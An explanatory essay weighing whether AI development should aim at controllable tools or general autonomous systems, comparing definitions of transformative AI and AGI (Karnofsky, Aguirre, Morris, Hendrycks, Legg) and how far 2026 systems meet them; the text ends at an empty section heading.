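# Transformative AI and AGI: should advanced AI aim at useful systems or at general autonomy?

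## The question and the argument behind it

AI can enter drug research in two ways. In one, a chemist gives a program a disease target and the program returns a ranked list of molecules that might act on it. The chemist makes a few of them in the laboratory, discards most and decides what to try next. In the other, a system runs the whole research programme. It picks the disease, designs the molecules, orders the experiments, reads the results and begins again, and people are told when a candidate drug is ready. Both routes might produce the same medicine, but they differ in how much of the work people still do and who makes the decisions.

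Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however the system works inside. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and many definitions add that it acts autonomously. AGI would very probably be transformative. Some researchers and campaigners hold that AI could change medicine, science and the economy this deeply without being AGI, while people stay in charge, and that developers should therefore build useful systems and stop short of general autonomous ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, takes this view in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, his long essay against AGI. He proposes to speed up medicine by giving biologists and chemists powerful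 tools, and sees no need for "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses".

Several other terms recur in this debate. A model is the trained core of an AI system, a large set of numbers that developers adjust on data until the system produces good predictions, text or images. Narrow AI does one task or a few related tasks, while a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own. For example, it might search the web, write and run a program, check the result and try something else. Developers usually make an agent by connecting a general-purpose model to software that carries out the actions the model chooses and sends back the results, so the same model can answer questions in one product and act as an agent in another.

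Capability is how well a system performs a given task, generality is how wide a range of tasks it can perform, and autonomy is how far it plans and acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A system can have a lot of one and little of the others. Aguirre's examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but does one modest task; a small language model, which is general but weak; and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but can do nothing else. He uses "AGI" only for systems that are high in all three. The program that ranks molecules might outdo every chemist at ranking and still have little generality and almost no autonomy. It is an example of tool AI, which informs people or carries out bounded work under their direction and leaves the important decisions to them.

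### How the question arose

AGI has been an ambition of AI researchers since the early days of the field, and it is now the declared goal of some of the largest AI companies. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to AGI that benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the aim as to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and contrasts this with a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. General AI is still the goal, but the newer document puts less stress on AGI than the charter did and more on the question of power, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) pointed out.

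The best-known early proposal to withhold autonomy from AI came from outside the laboratories. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected AGI to pursue its own goals and hoped to make those goals friendly to people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had overlooked software that works like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver instead of driving the car. He believed that an AGI running in this "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than one that acted. Some people had already told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He replied that such a race called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and that developers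 reckless enough to join it were unlikely to apply the institute's theory of friendliness.

Karnofsky's tool was still an AGI, but without the autonomy, whereas Aguirre objects to combining high capability, generality and autonomy in one system. People who call for "tools" today may mean the word in either sense, or may want something narrower than both.

Four years later Karnofsky supplied the other half of the vocabulary. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" as a term for the size of the change, one that left open which human abilities the machines would have. AI might bring about such a change, he suggested, by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them, or by speeding up a few very important areas of science while remaining limited in others. He put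 the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more. By 2019 the term had gained some currency among scholars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* of that year, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)

, criticised older terms such as "human-level AI" because they direct most of the concern to systems that are human-like or very general.

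The present campaign for tools instead of AGI dates from March 2025, when Aguirre published a revised version of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay he had first posted in November 2023. It calls on humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and sets out what to build in their place. Later in 2025 his institute began collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists about 134,000 signatures. In March 2026 a coalition including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contrasts "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" with a "race to replace" people. More than 900 individuals and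 313 organisations have signed it. Both texts would prohibit superintelligence for now, but neither goes as far as Aguirre's essay. For highly autonomous systems that people might struggle to control, the declaration asks for independent review before development begins, which is much weaker than a ban on AGI.

Economists have made a related demand out of concern for wages and jobs. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson wrote for Brookings (2026) that much current effort goes into automating tasks and into AGI-style capabilities, and less into tools that make workers more valuable, though they conceded that their evidence for this was anecdotal. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement entitled "We Must Act Now". Its organisers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describe it as a call for policies and institutions that ensure AI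 complements human abilities. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, so it is hard to read the statement as a rejection of AGI.

By the autumn, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to "pace the frontier". *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) describes Amodei's purpose as reaching a beneficial AGI without a catastrophe along the way, which is different from stopping short of AGI.

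This debate now concerns systems in use. General-purpose models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 Greg Brockman of OpenAI presented the company's Astra model and welcomed his audience to the AGI era, while admitting that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Mondaq's *Special Edition* recounts that within days Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November, Zvi (2026) wrote in *AI #195*, a weekly survey of the field, that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year, but also might not. Hattiangadi and colleagues regard warnings of an imminent AGI apocalypse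 as spurious. Whether or not these systems count as AGI, a developer who wanted to offer only tools would have to restrict products that customers already use as agents.

### The four premises

The case for useful systems comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI can transform society without AGI.
2. Such AI brings most of what people want from AI.
3. Such AI avoids most of the danger that AGI would bring.
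4. Developers and states can hold development there.

Therefore developers should make useful systems their goal, and stop short of general autonomous ones.

Aguirre comes nearest to defending the whole argument, though he hedges. He says tools can yield "(almost) everything" humanity wants and are "(probably, in principle)" manageable. He grants that cures for some diseases would come later without AGI and counts this as a real loss. He also argues for patience: if AGI has benefits that no tool can deliver, people can still get them once somebody knows how to build it safely, while a mistake made in haste could be irreversible. The argument then depends less on premise 2, because the lost benefits are mostly just postponed, although people who die of a disease in the meantime gain nothing from its later cure. Premise 4 also becomes easier to satisfy, because the hold has to last only until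 AGI is safe to build.

The premises can fail separately. Karnofsky counted a dramatic leap in surveillance among the changes that might prove transformative, and AI that caused such a leap would support premise 1 but not premise 2. Premise 3 is a comparison, and it allows that tools can do serious harm. Aguirre likens a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. Premise 4 is about companies and governments as much as machines, so a safe and useful design would not establish it. Someone who accepts the other three premises but rejects premise 4 may well conclude that it is best to make AGI safe, because somebody is going to build it. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires the value judgement that the danger avoided outweighs the benefits delayed or lost.

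Each premise has opponents, some of whom reject only part of it.

- Premise 1: Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, holds that truly huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", as he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He favours AI that complements workers all the same.
- Premise 2: Altman rejects it at least in practice, since he looks to truly general AI, in as many hands as possible, for the widespread flourishing he hopes to see.
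- Premise 3: Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied to Karnofsky that tool AI raises similar difficulties of specification and safety, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. The writer Michael Nielsen locates the basic danger in the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control. *AGI is not a milestone* disputes the premise from the opposite direction: AGI marks no critical point beyond which people lose control, which leaves little reason to draw a line just short of it.
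- Premise 4: John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution denies that policymakers know enough to steer AI, in a post quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). President Trump said in July 2026 that he did not want to restrict AI companies and see the United States come second to China, in remarks carried in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*.

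## Transformative AI: a term defined by effects

Whether AI can transform society without AGI depends on how big a change counts as a transformation. Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 while helping Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, choose its causes. He wanted to know the most that each cause could matter, so he started from the largest changes in history. The agricultural and industrial revolutions stood out because both had permanently altered the nature of civilisation. He therefore roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as either of them.

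This left a great deal to judgement, as he admitted, and he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative under it if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists would need to do, without human help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of all wages.
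- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The detailed definition's descriptions of research and paid work concern what AI can do, while the rough definition concerns how AI changes the world. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but noted that neither strictly implies the other. AI that could do most paid work but was never used would meet only the detailed definition. AI that helped scientists remake the economy but could never work alone would meet the rough definition and might fail the detailed one.

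Karnofsky expected that superintelligence, AGI or "high-level machine intelligence" (AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person) would be able to do most paid work, so "transformative AI" would normally include them. The term also includes systems that outperform people in only a few domains, such as the ones he imagined for scientific research and surveillance.

He gave two reasons for wanting the wider term. First, the additional systems it covered might deserve attention even if their benefits and dangers differed from those of superintelligence. Second, his forecast relied on it. A 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years was easier to defend if many paths led there, including some that did not require machines to copy most of what a brain does. A forecast for AGI alone would have needed a separate argument.

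### How large a change

According to Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had heard that AI would bring a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change in these measures after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the later waves of technology known as the second and third industrial revolutions.

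That is a very high bar for premise 1. AI that cured several cancers and taught every child to read might not meet that bar, even though it would give many people most of what they hope for from AI. Someone who wants useful systems could therefore lose the argument over premise 1 and still have much of their case for building them.

Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed lower bars as well. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is one of their examples, since trying to do without it now would disrupt health care and trade and very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. They sort irreversible changes into three levels by how many parts of life the changes affect and how extreme they are.

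Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity would be one sign of this change. Radically transformative AI could also radically alter the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

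The labels are easy to confuse because "transformative AI" without a qualifier refers here to the middle level, while Karnofsky's definition matches the radical one. A minister who says that AI will be as transformative as electricity is forecasting change well below Karnofsky's threshold. Premise 1 uses his threshold, so only the radical level would satisfy it.

### Definitions that count work or output

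A revolution is hard to measure, so other researchers have looked for something they could count. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This definition requires replacement, so AI that doubled every worker's output but replaced nobody would not qualify, however much it changed society.

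The definition doesn't specify how general the AI must be, though, so the survey behind it could cover both narrow and general systems. In the summer of 2018, the researchers questioned people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. Without using the term "transformative AI", they asked when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid for. They asked separately about a group of narrow systems that together would cover the tasks and about a single, broadly capable system.

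The median respondent gave even odds that narrow systems could together do half of the tasks within 10 years and 90 percent within 25. The median for a single system to do 90 percent was 32.5 years. For 99 percent of tasks, both medians were 50 years. These experts evidently thought that a set of narrow systems could take over most work somewhat sooner than one general system could. That favours premise 1, but the survey is old. Developers have since made much of their progress with general-purpose models, each of which covers many tasks, so the results are now weak evidence about which route AI will take.

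Shares of tasks also shift as work changes. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) notes that machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800, and that people have moved on to other work. Karnofsky avoided this problem by fixing his list of tasks as of 2016.

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the same three economists later defined AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. The research organisation RAND explains total factor productivity as the growth left over after accounting for more hours of work and more capital. Both tools and autonomous systems could meet this definition if they raised output enough.

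Some recent economics papers have moved back towards defining the term by capability. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* is about systems that can automate essentially all work. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (*Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*) asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume a technology like a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest human minds in virtually every cognitive domain.

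If the term means this, premise 1 is false by definition, because transformative AI is then at least AGI. Growiec and colleagues quote Karnofsky's rough definition directly after their own, as if the two were equivalent, although his does not mention the replacement of labour. They also classify a future in which AI remains a tool as "non-transformative", and they have an economic argument for this. In their model, a tool needs human thought to complement it, and because the supply of human thought grows slowly, it limits how much additional AI can contribute. That assumption can be tested against evidence, whereas a dispute about the definition is only about which word to use. A good deal of the apparent disagreement over premise 1 may be of this second kind.

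### Whether either one requires the other

AGI would not necessarily be transformative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A company might keep an AGI to itself for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. An AGI that cost far more to run than a human employee would probably not change much either.

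The delay after release can also be long. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. But Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long. Software spreads almost instantly over the internet, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might help with its own deployment. An AGI could therefore exist without transforming anything, but perhaps not for long once people could buy it.

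AGI may already exist without transformative AI. Growiec and colleagues cite evidence that today's models qualify as AGI, in the sense of matching or surpassing people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but say that the transformation has not yet occurred. The first claim depends on a fairly undemanding definition of AGI.

AI could also be transformative without being AGI, and surveillance is the usual example. A state that could have machines watch everyone might be able to suppress dissent permanently, and those machines would not need to be able to write software or run a company. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone believe that a government with enough money could already do much of this, and that the outcome will depend more on politics than on technology. They place surveillance at the narrow level, but concede that it could matter far more if it produced lasting authoritarian rule.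 Karnofsky said only that it would depend on the details. Surveillance shows that transformative AI and AGI are distinct concepts, but it is much less clear that it would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

A better argument for premise 1 comes from history. The industrial revolution happened without machine intelligence, and Karnofsky attributes both the agricultural and industrial revolutions largely to technologies and ideas that people worked out themselves. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that probably no single invention caused either revolution, since changes on this scale seem to come from clusters of technologies. They think AI could be such a cluster, because the same methods yield language software, image recognition and robotics. A large enough collection of AI tools, used by people, might then change society as much as steam, coal and factories did.

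A transformation through tools might also take as long as Britain's industrial revolution, which lasted about a century. Karnofsky's definitions set no deadline, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe his transition as much faster. A slow transformation would still satisfy premise 1, but it would disappoint people who want cures within their lifetimes.

Transformative AI and AGI come closest in Karnofsky's detailed definition. A scientist reads, picks a question, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and decides what to try next. AI that could do all of this without help would need a wide range of abilities and a great deal of autonomy, even if it worked in only one field. Sarma and colleagues list the automation of scientific research among the existing definitions of AGI. AI that could do the tasks behind most jobs or wages is very close to OpenAI's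 definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work".

Transformative AI and AGI do not fully overlap. Karnofsky wrote of "AI systems" in the plural, so many narrow programs could together cover the tasks without any general system. His list of jobs also includes manual work, which an AGI could not do without capable robots. Still, one of his three descriptions requires AI that can do a scientist's whole job, another requires AI that can do most paid work, and the third suggests surveillance and weapons. The tools Aguirre wants to give biologists and chemists would count as transformative only under the rough definition.

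Karnofsky stressed unaided research to distinguish transformative AI clearly from the AI of 2016, not because he thought such tools too weak. He added that scientists working with AI might make faster progress than AI alone. Premise 1 is therefore coherent, and the history of technology gives it some support. Whether AI that still depends on people at many steps could bring about so large a change depends on facts about laboratories and economies, not on definitions.

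### Certain only in hindsight

Nobody can be sure that an AI system meets a definition based on effects until those effects have arrived. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, even a technology that an AI had developed alone would count only once people credited it with the transition. Muehlhauser suggests that by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been certain to transform the world, although most of its effects came later. He thinks developments in AI could similarly settle the outcome decades before anyone can observe it.

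Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deal with this by defining each level by the *potential* for change. A system can then qualify before the change happens, but the definition now depends on a forecast, so two people who agree on everything a system can do may still disagree on whether it is transformative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not expect a sharp boundary, and would follow many indicators together, from wages and productivity to interest rates. Some indicators could mislead; Agrawal and colleagues cite Coyle and Poquiz's finding that GDP, the usual measure of an economy's output, misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

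Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely used. Policies on jobs and education can wait for effects on the economy. The same reasoning applies to a plan to stop short of AGI. A regulator can test a model for capability, generality and autonomy before release, however imperfectly, but has no test for whether its effects will be transformative. Developers therefore cannot use "transformative" to decide where to stop, although the term can describe what advocates of useful systems hope to achieve.

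### AI in late 2026 under each definition

Effects on the scale of the industrial revolution have not appeared in the statistics. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on the labour market as relatively muted so far, although people use AI far more than before. They think the data fit either a modest change to the economy or the very beginning of an extreme one. In the scenario they call transformative, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. That would still be less than half of all useful work, so it would not meet the definition in the 2019 survey.

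American productivity growth has risen from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, but the think tank EIG (2026) notes that the rise began while investment in AI was still small. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity* calls an increase of this size substantial but "hardly unprecedented", since a similar boom occurred between 1995 and 2004.

| Definition | Does AI in late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough: a transition like the industrial revolution | Not visibly; one may have begun |
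| Karnofsky, detailed: all the work of scientists on a technology that drives the transition | No |
| Karnofsky, detailed: the tasks behind most jobs or over half of wages | Probably not, though the wage test is the closer of the two |
| Karnofsky, detailed: surveillance, weapons or similar as the main driver | No |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Very probably, since potential is enough |
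| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Disputed, since it depends on a forecast |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues: people replaced in half of useful work | No |
| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger: productivity growth three to five times the average | No |
| Growiec and colleagues: every valuable task done better by machines | No |

AI's use in surveillance is enough to meet the narrow level. Software development may also qualify, since coding is one of the few areas where Growiec and colleagues do not find AI's economic impact disappointing. The test of jobs and wages concerns what AI is able to do, so a lack of change in employment figures doesn't show whether AI meets it. Most of the world's jobs probably include too much physical work for current robots, but desk work accounts for a larger share of wages than of jobs, and general-purpose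 models can already do a lot of it.

AI research is the most interesting candidate in scientific work, because AI that builds better AI could drive the whole transition. Sarma and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model "that was instrumental in creating itself". Being instrumental is much less than performing all the necessary functions of human scientists. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that AI can now produce extremely difficult research, but a theorem would count under this definition only if it led to a technology that changed the world.

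## AGI: capability, generality and autonomy

AGI looks like an easier threshold for regulators to use than transformative AI, because they can test a system before anyone knows what it will do to society. But people who use the term AGI disagree about what to test for. Some definitions require a system to work unsupervised, while others would include a program that only answers questions.

The term AGI dates from a 1997 paper on military technology, in which Mark Gubrud used it for AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Some later definitions are economic. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly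 treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits, and *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists a definition of 10 percent growth in world GDP. Such figures are a poor measure of a machine's intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

### What each definition requires

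OpenAI's charter defines an AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains "highly autonomous" as doing the work without a person directing every action. A program that gave perfect legal advice but left lawyers to act on it would not qualify as an AGI.

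Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that economic value may not capture everything people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity. It also appears only once someone deploys the system, and legal or social obstacles might prevent that. The group, all at Google DeepMind and including Legg, prefer to ask what a system could do. They sort AI systems by performance and generality. Performance has five levels:

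- emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- superhuman: better than everyone

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems as narrow or general. They call a general system a competent AGI if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't need a body. They think this level matches most earlier ideas of AGI, and that OpenAI's definition is closer to their exceptional level.

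They grade autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Better systems make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but nobody has to use those levels, so a company could build an AGI and never let it act alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the framework highly for making this explicit.

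Morris and colleagues also don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must master, and they offer no benchmark. They treat generality as all or nothing, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are.

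Hendrycks and colleagues do supply the tasks. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percent to a system's score, and a score of 100 percent is AGI.

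GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. The equal weights are also only one of several reasonable choices.

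Their list of abilities includes planning, but not permission to carry out the plan. They use other names for AI that can survive and acquire resources on its own, AI that can run AI research without people, and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Google DeepMind's later *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes a similar approach. It proposes a taxonomy of human cognition, on the grounds that existing tests cover too little of it and provide poor comparisons between AI and people.

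Legg now distinguishes minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* recounts that in September 2026 he was still comfortable with that forecast and told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Inc. Russia reported that he raised the 50 percent estimate to 65 percent in November, amid a series of scientific results that researchers had obtained with AI.

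It is unclear whether a passive system could be a minimal AGI. Legg's definition mentions an agent, but its criterion is the range of tasks the system can do. Most people can complete a project lasting weeks with little direction, and if that is one of the tasks, a program that only answers questions would not qualify.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has a much stricter definition of AGI. In remarks that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he says it must have every human cognitive capability, including the kind that produced general relativity, as well as physical intelligence. Even so, he said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

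| Definition | Performance | Range | Could a system with no autonomy qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people | Most economically valuable work | No |
| Morris and colleagues, competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Yes |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | Unclear |
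| Hassabis | The most gifted people | All cognitive abilities, plus physical ones | Probably not, since controlling a body means acting from moment to moment |
| METR | Expert | Nearly all non-physical work, including projects that last months | No |
| Aguirre | High | Wide | No |

A program that could answer any question better than every living expert, but did nothing else, would be superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition. It would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

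"Autonomy" can mean what a system is able to do alone or what it is allowed to do alone. A system may be able to carry out a month's work alone even if no one lets it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the second sense, treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision separate from capability. It grades an agent by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Under this definition, a developer can reduce an agent's autonomy by requiring a person to approve each step. But the agent keeps its abilities, so someone else may be able to restore its autonomy by removing the approvals.

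### Where Aguirre puts the line

Aguirre reserves the term "AGI" for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (roughly what others call capability). He thinks many people already have this combination in mind when they hope for AGI's benefits or fear its risks.

When he wrote, only humans combined all three. He said AI still lacked, among other things, reliable learning and memory for intelligence, planning and self-direction for autonomy, and flexible problem-solving for generality. He conceded that current techniques might be unable to supply some of these, but advised against betting on failure because so many talented people were working on the problem.

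The three properties matter together because each extends what the others can do. An autonomous system with one narrow skill can cause only certain kinds of trouble, and a highly capable general system that does not act on its own depends on people to use its answers. Aguirre therefore regards systems with one of the properties as the least problematic, wants major efforts to manage systems with two, and would prohibit full AGI, which has all three.

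Aguirre doesn't specify how high "high" is. This matters because Keep the Future Human lists "general systems at human but not superhuman level" among its acceptable tools. Morris and colleagues would already call such a system a competent AGI. If it also acted on its own, many people would say that Aguirre's list allows the kind of system he set out to stop.

### Four hard cases

A car that could drive itself anywhere would have a lot of autonomy, since it would decide when to brake or pull out without a passenger's approval. Morris and colleagues would rate it as exceptional or superhuman narrow AI. It would do a job that now supports many families, but it would not meet any of the definitions of AGI in the table because it could do nothing else.

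AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is also narrow. Morris and colleagues rate it superhuman, above the world's top scientists at this one task. They also use AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding, as their example of the second-highest level of autonomy, where AI drives the interaction and people give guidance. But AlphaFold only predicts a structure when given a sequence. The rating seems to reflect how heavily scientists rely on the program. If autonomy means planning and acting without direction, AlphaFold has almost none.

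The definitions differ most in how they classify a chat model that only answers questions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas's explanation, which Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is that a model must learn a good deal about the world to predict the next word of a text. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable, and classed those models as emerging AGI. A better model could reach their higher levels while still only answering questions. Aguirre would still consider such a model a passive "oracle" and would allow it.

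A coding agent of 2026 is the hardest case, because the product is narrower than the model inside it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work across a large codebase, test applications and run for long stretches with less human help than earlier models, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). OpenAI also showed Astra designing a circuit board and filling out a tax return, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The model can fill routine gaps in its instructions and ask about details that might change the outcome, which is close to the ability to seek help that Morris and colleagues look for. The coding agent is therefore a general and fairly autonomous system, although a company that used it only for programming might think of it as narrow AI.

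Whether Astra is AGI depends on the requirement. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating whole workflows. Astra can therefore do a great deal of work autonomously, but it may not outperform people at most valuable jobs.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how hard it can be to measure even capability. The test puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions and checks whether it can discover the rules and the aim. The same Astra model scored 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 percent without that software. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a related workaround, in which developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long texts to read. They would not accept this as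 a substitute for learning from experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra's result did not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

### Three ways to stop short of AGI

If AGI needs all three properties, then a developer can avoid it by limiting any one of them. "Not AGI" can therefore mean three different restrictions:

- A limit on capability would allow general agents as long as they stayed weak enough for people to manage.
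- A limit on generality would allow the driverless car and AlphaFold, however far they surpassed people, but not today's all-purpose chatbots.
- A limit on autonomy would allow a chatbot of any breadth and skill, but not the coding agent, unless a person directed its work or approved its steps.

Two opponents of AGI could therefore disagree about which current products to withdraw. Karnofsky's 2012 proposal limited only autonomy. A strict enough limit on any one of capability, generality or autonomy would satisfy Aguirre's rule, although he would still want systems that combined the other two to be tightly managed.

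The first premise, that AI can transform society without AGI, also divides into three claims. AlphaFold is evidence of what narrow systems can do for science, but not of what a general model could do if it had to wait for approval before acting. The success of coding agents is weak evidence of what either kind of system could achieve.

### Whether AGI is a useful milestone

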